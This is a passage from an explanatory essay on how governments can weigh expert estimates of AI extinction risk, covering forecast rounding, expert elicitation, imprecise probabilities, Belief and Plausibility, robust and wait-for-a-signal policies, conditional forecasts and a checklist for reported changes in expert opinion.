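Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, so their exact numbers contained real information. However, they made these forecasts an average of 76 days before each question closed, and the data include no questions about events many years away. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the median score got 32% worse for superforecasters but improved by 0.5% for forecasters as a whole. Most median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI fall in this range.

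There is good evidence for distinguishing 3% from 8% when a superforecaster is forecasting the next few months, but no such evidence when an AI researcher is estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. Rounding the researcher's estimate wouldn't make it any better, though, and could hide how far it is from a decision threshold. Governments should keep the original numbers and avoid giving much weight to small differences between them.

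### When to ask experts

M. Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that careful elicitation can be a valuable addition to other evidence, but that on some topics nobody knows enough to make informed predictions. Morgan would use elicitation only when the best available research doesn't provide enough knowledge to make a timely decision.

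By this standard, AI researchers are better placed to judge which tasks machines will soon be able to do than whether AI will cause extinction, which also depends on governments, companies and wars. The survey format matters too. Morgan's slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, define elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments", whereas ESPAI covers many subjects in about 15 minutes. Such a survey can show how widespread a concern is, but to choose between expensive policies, a government should pay a smaller group of experts to spend days on the question, and fund research at the same time.

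### Using a range instead of one number

Experts or policymakers can report a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. This is more honest than a single number when the answer depends heavily on the wording. But if the range includes the 3% threshold, the government needs another rule to decide. It could prepare for the highest risk in the range, or act only if the whole range is above the threshold. It could also minimize its largest possible regret, which is how much worse its choice turns out than the best option would have. These three rules can lead to different decisions.

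| Range for the risk | Prepare for the highest risk | Minimize the largest regret | Act only if the whole range is above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | Pay | Pay | Don't pay |
| 1 in 15 million to 5% | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |

In this example, minimizing regret amounts to comparing the middle of the range with 3%. The government would still be relying on a single number, which depends only on the lowest and highest answers. If someone persuaded it to raise the top of the second range from 5% to 7%, it would decide to pay.

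*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. If three sides of a six-sided die are visible, and one has a star while the other two are blank, the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

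Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that when policymakers ask experts for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A 25% estimate could come from an expert who thinks the evidence is nearly complete and points mostly toward safety, or from one who has only a little evidence on each side. More research would probably change the second expert's estimate far more than the first's.

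The drawback is that the analyst must also choose how to combine the experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats disagreement.

| Meaning of the remaining percentages | Treatment of disagreement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None needed | 32% | 100% |
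| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Remove it and rescale (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

Multiplying the two experts' weights gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20) and 68% for agreement on safety (0.85 × 0.80), which leaves 29% for disagreement. Dempster's rule divides the 3% by the 71% on which they agree, which gives about 4% for catastrophe. These rules assume independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. For such cases, Lohn suggests a method closer to an average. Lohn acknowledges that experts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, so their answers may be less accurate. The two extra questions are useful even without the formulas, but researchers should check whether experts answer them consistently when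 asked twice.

### Plans that work across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Suppose the government has a cheaper option, such as backup systems for power and payments. It costs 1 unit, provides 0.9 units of ordinary benefits by limiting damage from hackers and storms, and removes 40% of the risk from AI. The table shows the expected total cost of each option.

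| Option | Almost no risk | 2% risk | 5% risk | 8% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |
| Backup systems | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Full measure | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the risk is between zero and 8%, backup systems are at most 1.9 units worse than the best choice, compared with up to 3 units for the full measure and 5 for doing nothing. An estimate that shifts within this range is therefore not a major problem for a government that chooses backup systems.

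However, a plan that is safe over one range of risk estimates can fail badly over a wider one. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project estimated a 25% risk, and at that level backup systems would cost 12.1 units more than the full measure. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways similarly argued that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible. A government that checks only the low estimates will tend to choose cheap measures that leave most of a large risk in place.

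Recent proposals rely heavily on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which resilience becomes central and making AI systems behave as intended is only one part. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. These proposals make sense for harms that a country can recover from, but resilience is a weaker answer to extinction, where the main benefit has to come from prevention.

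### Waiting for a warning sign

Another option is to decide now what to do, but act only if a warning sign appears. Suppose the risk is 5% today, and a test next year will show that it is either 17% (a one-in-four chance) or 1%. Taking the full measure now costs 3 units. Waiting, and taking it only if the test shows 17%, costs 1.5 units on average (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1).

Waiting is only worthwhile if the test is good and the measure still works next year. The advantage disappears if the test misses the danger 43% of the time, or if the price triples because the government has to act in a hurry. Harm could also occur before the test. A government can limit these costs by passing the law and training staff in advance, but the money and political effort are wasted if the sign never appears.

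The warning sign should be measurable, and expert surveys are poorly suited to providing one. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each survey has a new sample of 1,000 people, the average will rise by at least one percentage point about one time in eight by chance. The median is no better, because when people answer in round numbers, it can stay the same despite a real change in opinion.

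Measured AI capabilities are a better basis for strategy than unstable estimates, but only if the measure tracks the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, because the question required only good results on graduate exams, but they argue that such results can't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

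Frequent measurement also matters. In spring 2026, within three weeks of LEAP's survey opening, a new model achieved most of the progress that the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year. A government that reviews its indicators once a year could learn of such a jump many months late.

### Forecasts under different conditions

Conditional forecasts split one uncertain estimate into parts that a planner can use separately. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and four other groups to forecast the US economy after slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. They also asked how likely each scenario was and what several policies would achieve.

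The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but every group's median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year, not far above standard forecasts. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of adults who are working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050, though only part of this fall would be due to AI. A planner who saw only the overall forecast could easily miss the need to prepare for rapid progress.

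Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. If they are right, studies of how companies use AI would reduce the disagreement more than another survey of AI timelines. Conditional forecasts can also show that the case for a policy depends less on an estimate than it seems to. If retraining workers is worthwhile in all three scenarios, a government can start without knowing which is most likely.

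Probability estimates can mislead when they are conditional on a policy. Suppose the danger is equally likely to look high or low, and a law would reduce the risk of catastrophe in either case, but politicians are more likely to pass it when the danger looks high.

| | Danger looks high | Danger looks low | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk if it passes | 6% | 1% | 5.0% |
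| Risk if it doesn't pass | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |

An expert who correctly forecasts the overall risk will put it at 5.0% if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't, so the law will seem harmful. Researchers can avoid this by asking experts to imagine that a coin flip decides whether the law passes, since its passing would then give no information about the danger.

For AI, it is also hard to define what would happen without a policy. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies make AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no clear case in which nobody works on safety. Survey designers would have to describe in detail what happens without the policy. Each added condition also makes a survey longer. Asking about three scenarios, each with and without a law, requires six forecasts instead of one.

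### A checklist for reported changes

Reports about expert opinion often lead with a change in estimates, such as an earlier date or a higher risk. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, argue that policymakers use expert evidence like data and should therefore examine it as critically as they would data. Before relying on a reported change, a reader can ask five questions.

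1. Did the same people answer both times? If not, check whether researchers recruited both groups in the same way and whether similar kinds of people responded. If a panel lost members, look for results from those who stayed.
2. Was the wording the same? This includes the definition of the event, the answer scale, the years or probabilities offered, the examples, the earlier questions, and whether experts saw their previous answers.
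3. Did researchers combine the answers in the same way? A change from a median to a mean, or from one kind of fitted curve to another, can move the result when no answer has changed.
4. Is the change larger than retest noise? Random error with a standard deviation of 10 points typically changes one person's answer by about 14 points, but the average of a 100-person panel by only about 1.4.
5. Is there a known cause? The best evidence is a change that appears soon after specific news, affects related questions in the expected way, and matches the reasons experts give. The passage of time can also be the cause.

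The next table applies these questions to the change between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 ESPAI, the change between two rounds of ESPAI, and the change in LEAP experts' rating of AI's impact on society.

| Question | 50% date for human-level AI: 2040 to 2061 | 50% date for HLMI: 2060 to 2047 | Impact by 2040: level 7.86 to 8.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people? | No | No, but the recruitment was similar | Many of them |
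| Same wording? | No | Almost | Yes |
| Same aggregation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larger than noise? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Known cause? | Different questions | Probably new AI systems | Probably news about AI |

The first change is not evidence that anyone became more skeptical. The second and third probably reflect real changes in opinion, although neither survey tested the cause directly. A government deciding whether to respond would still have to work out which of its plans depend on whether HLMI arrives in 2047 or 2060.
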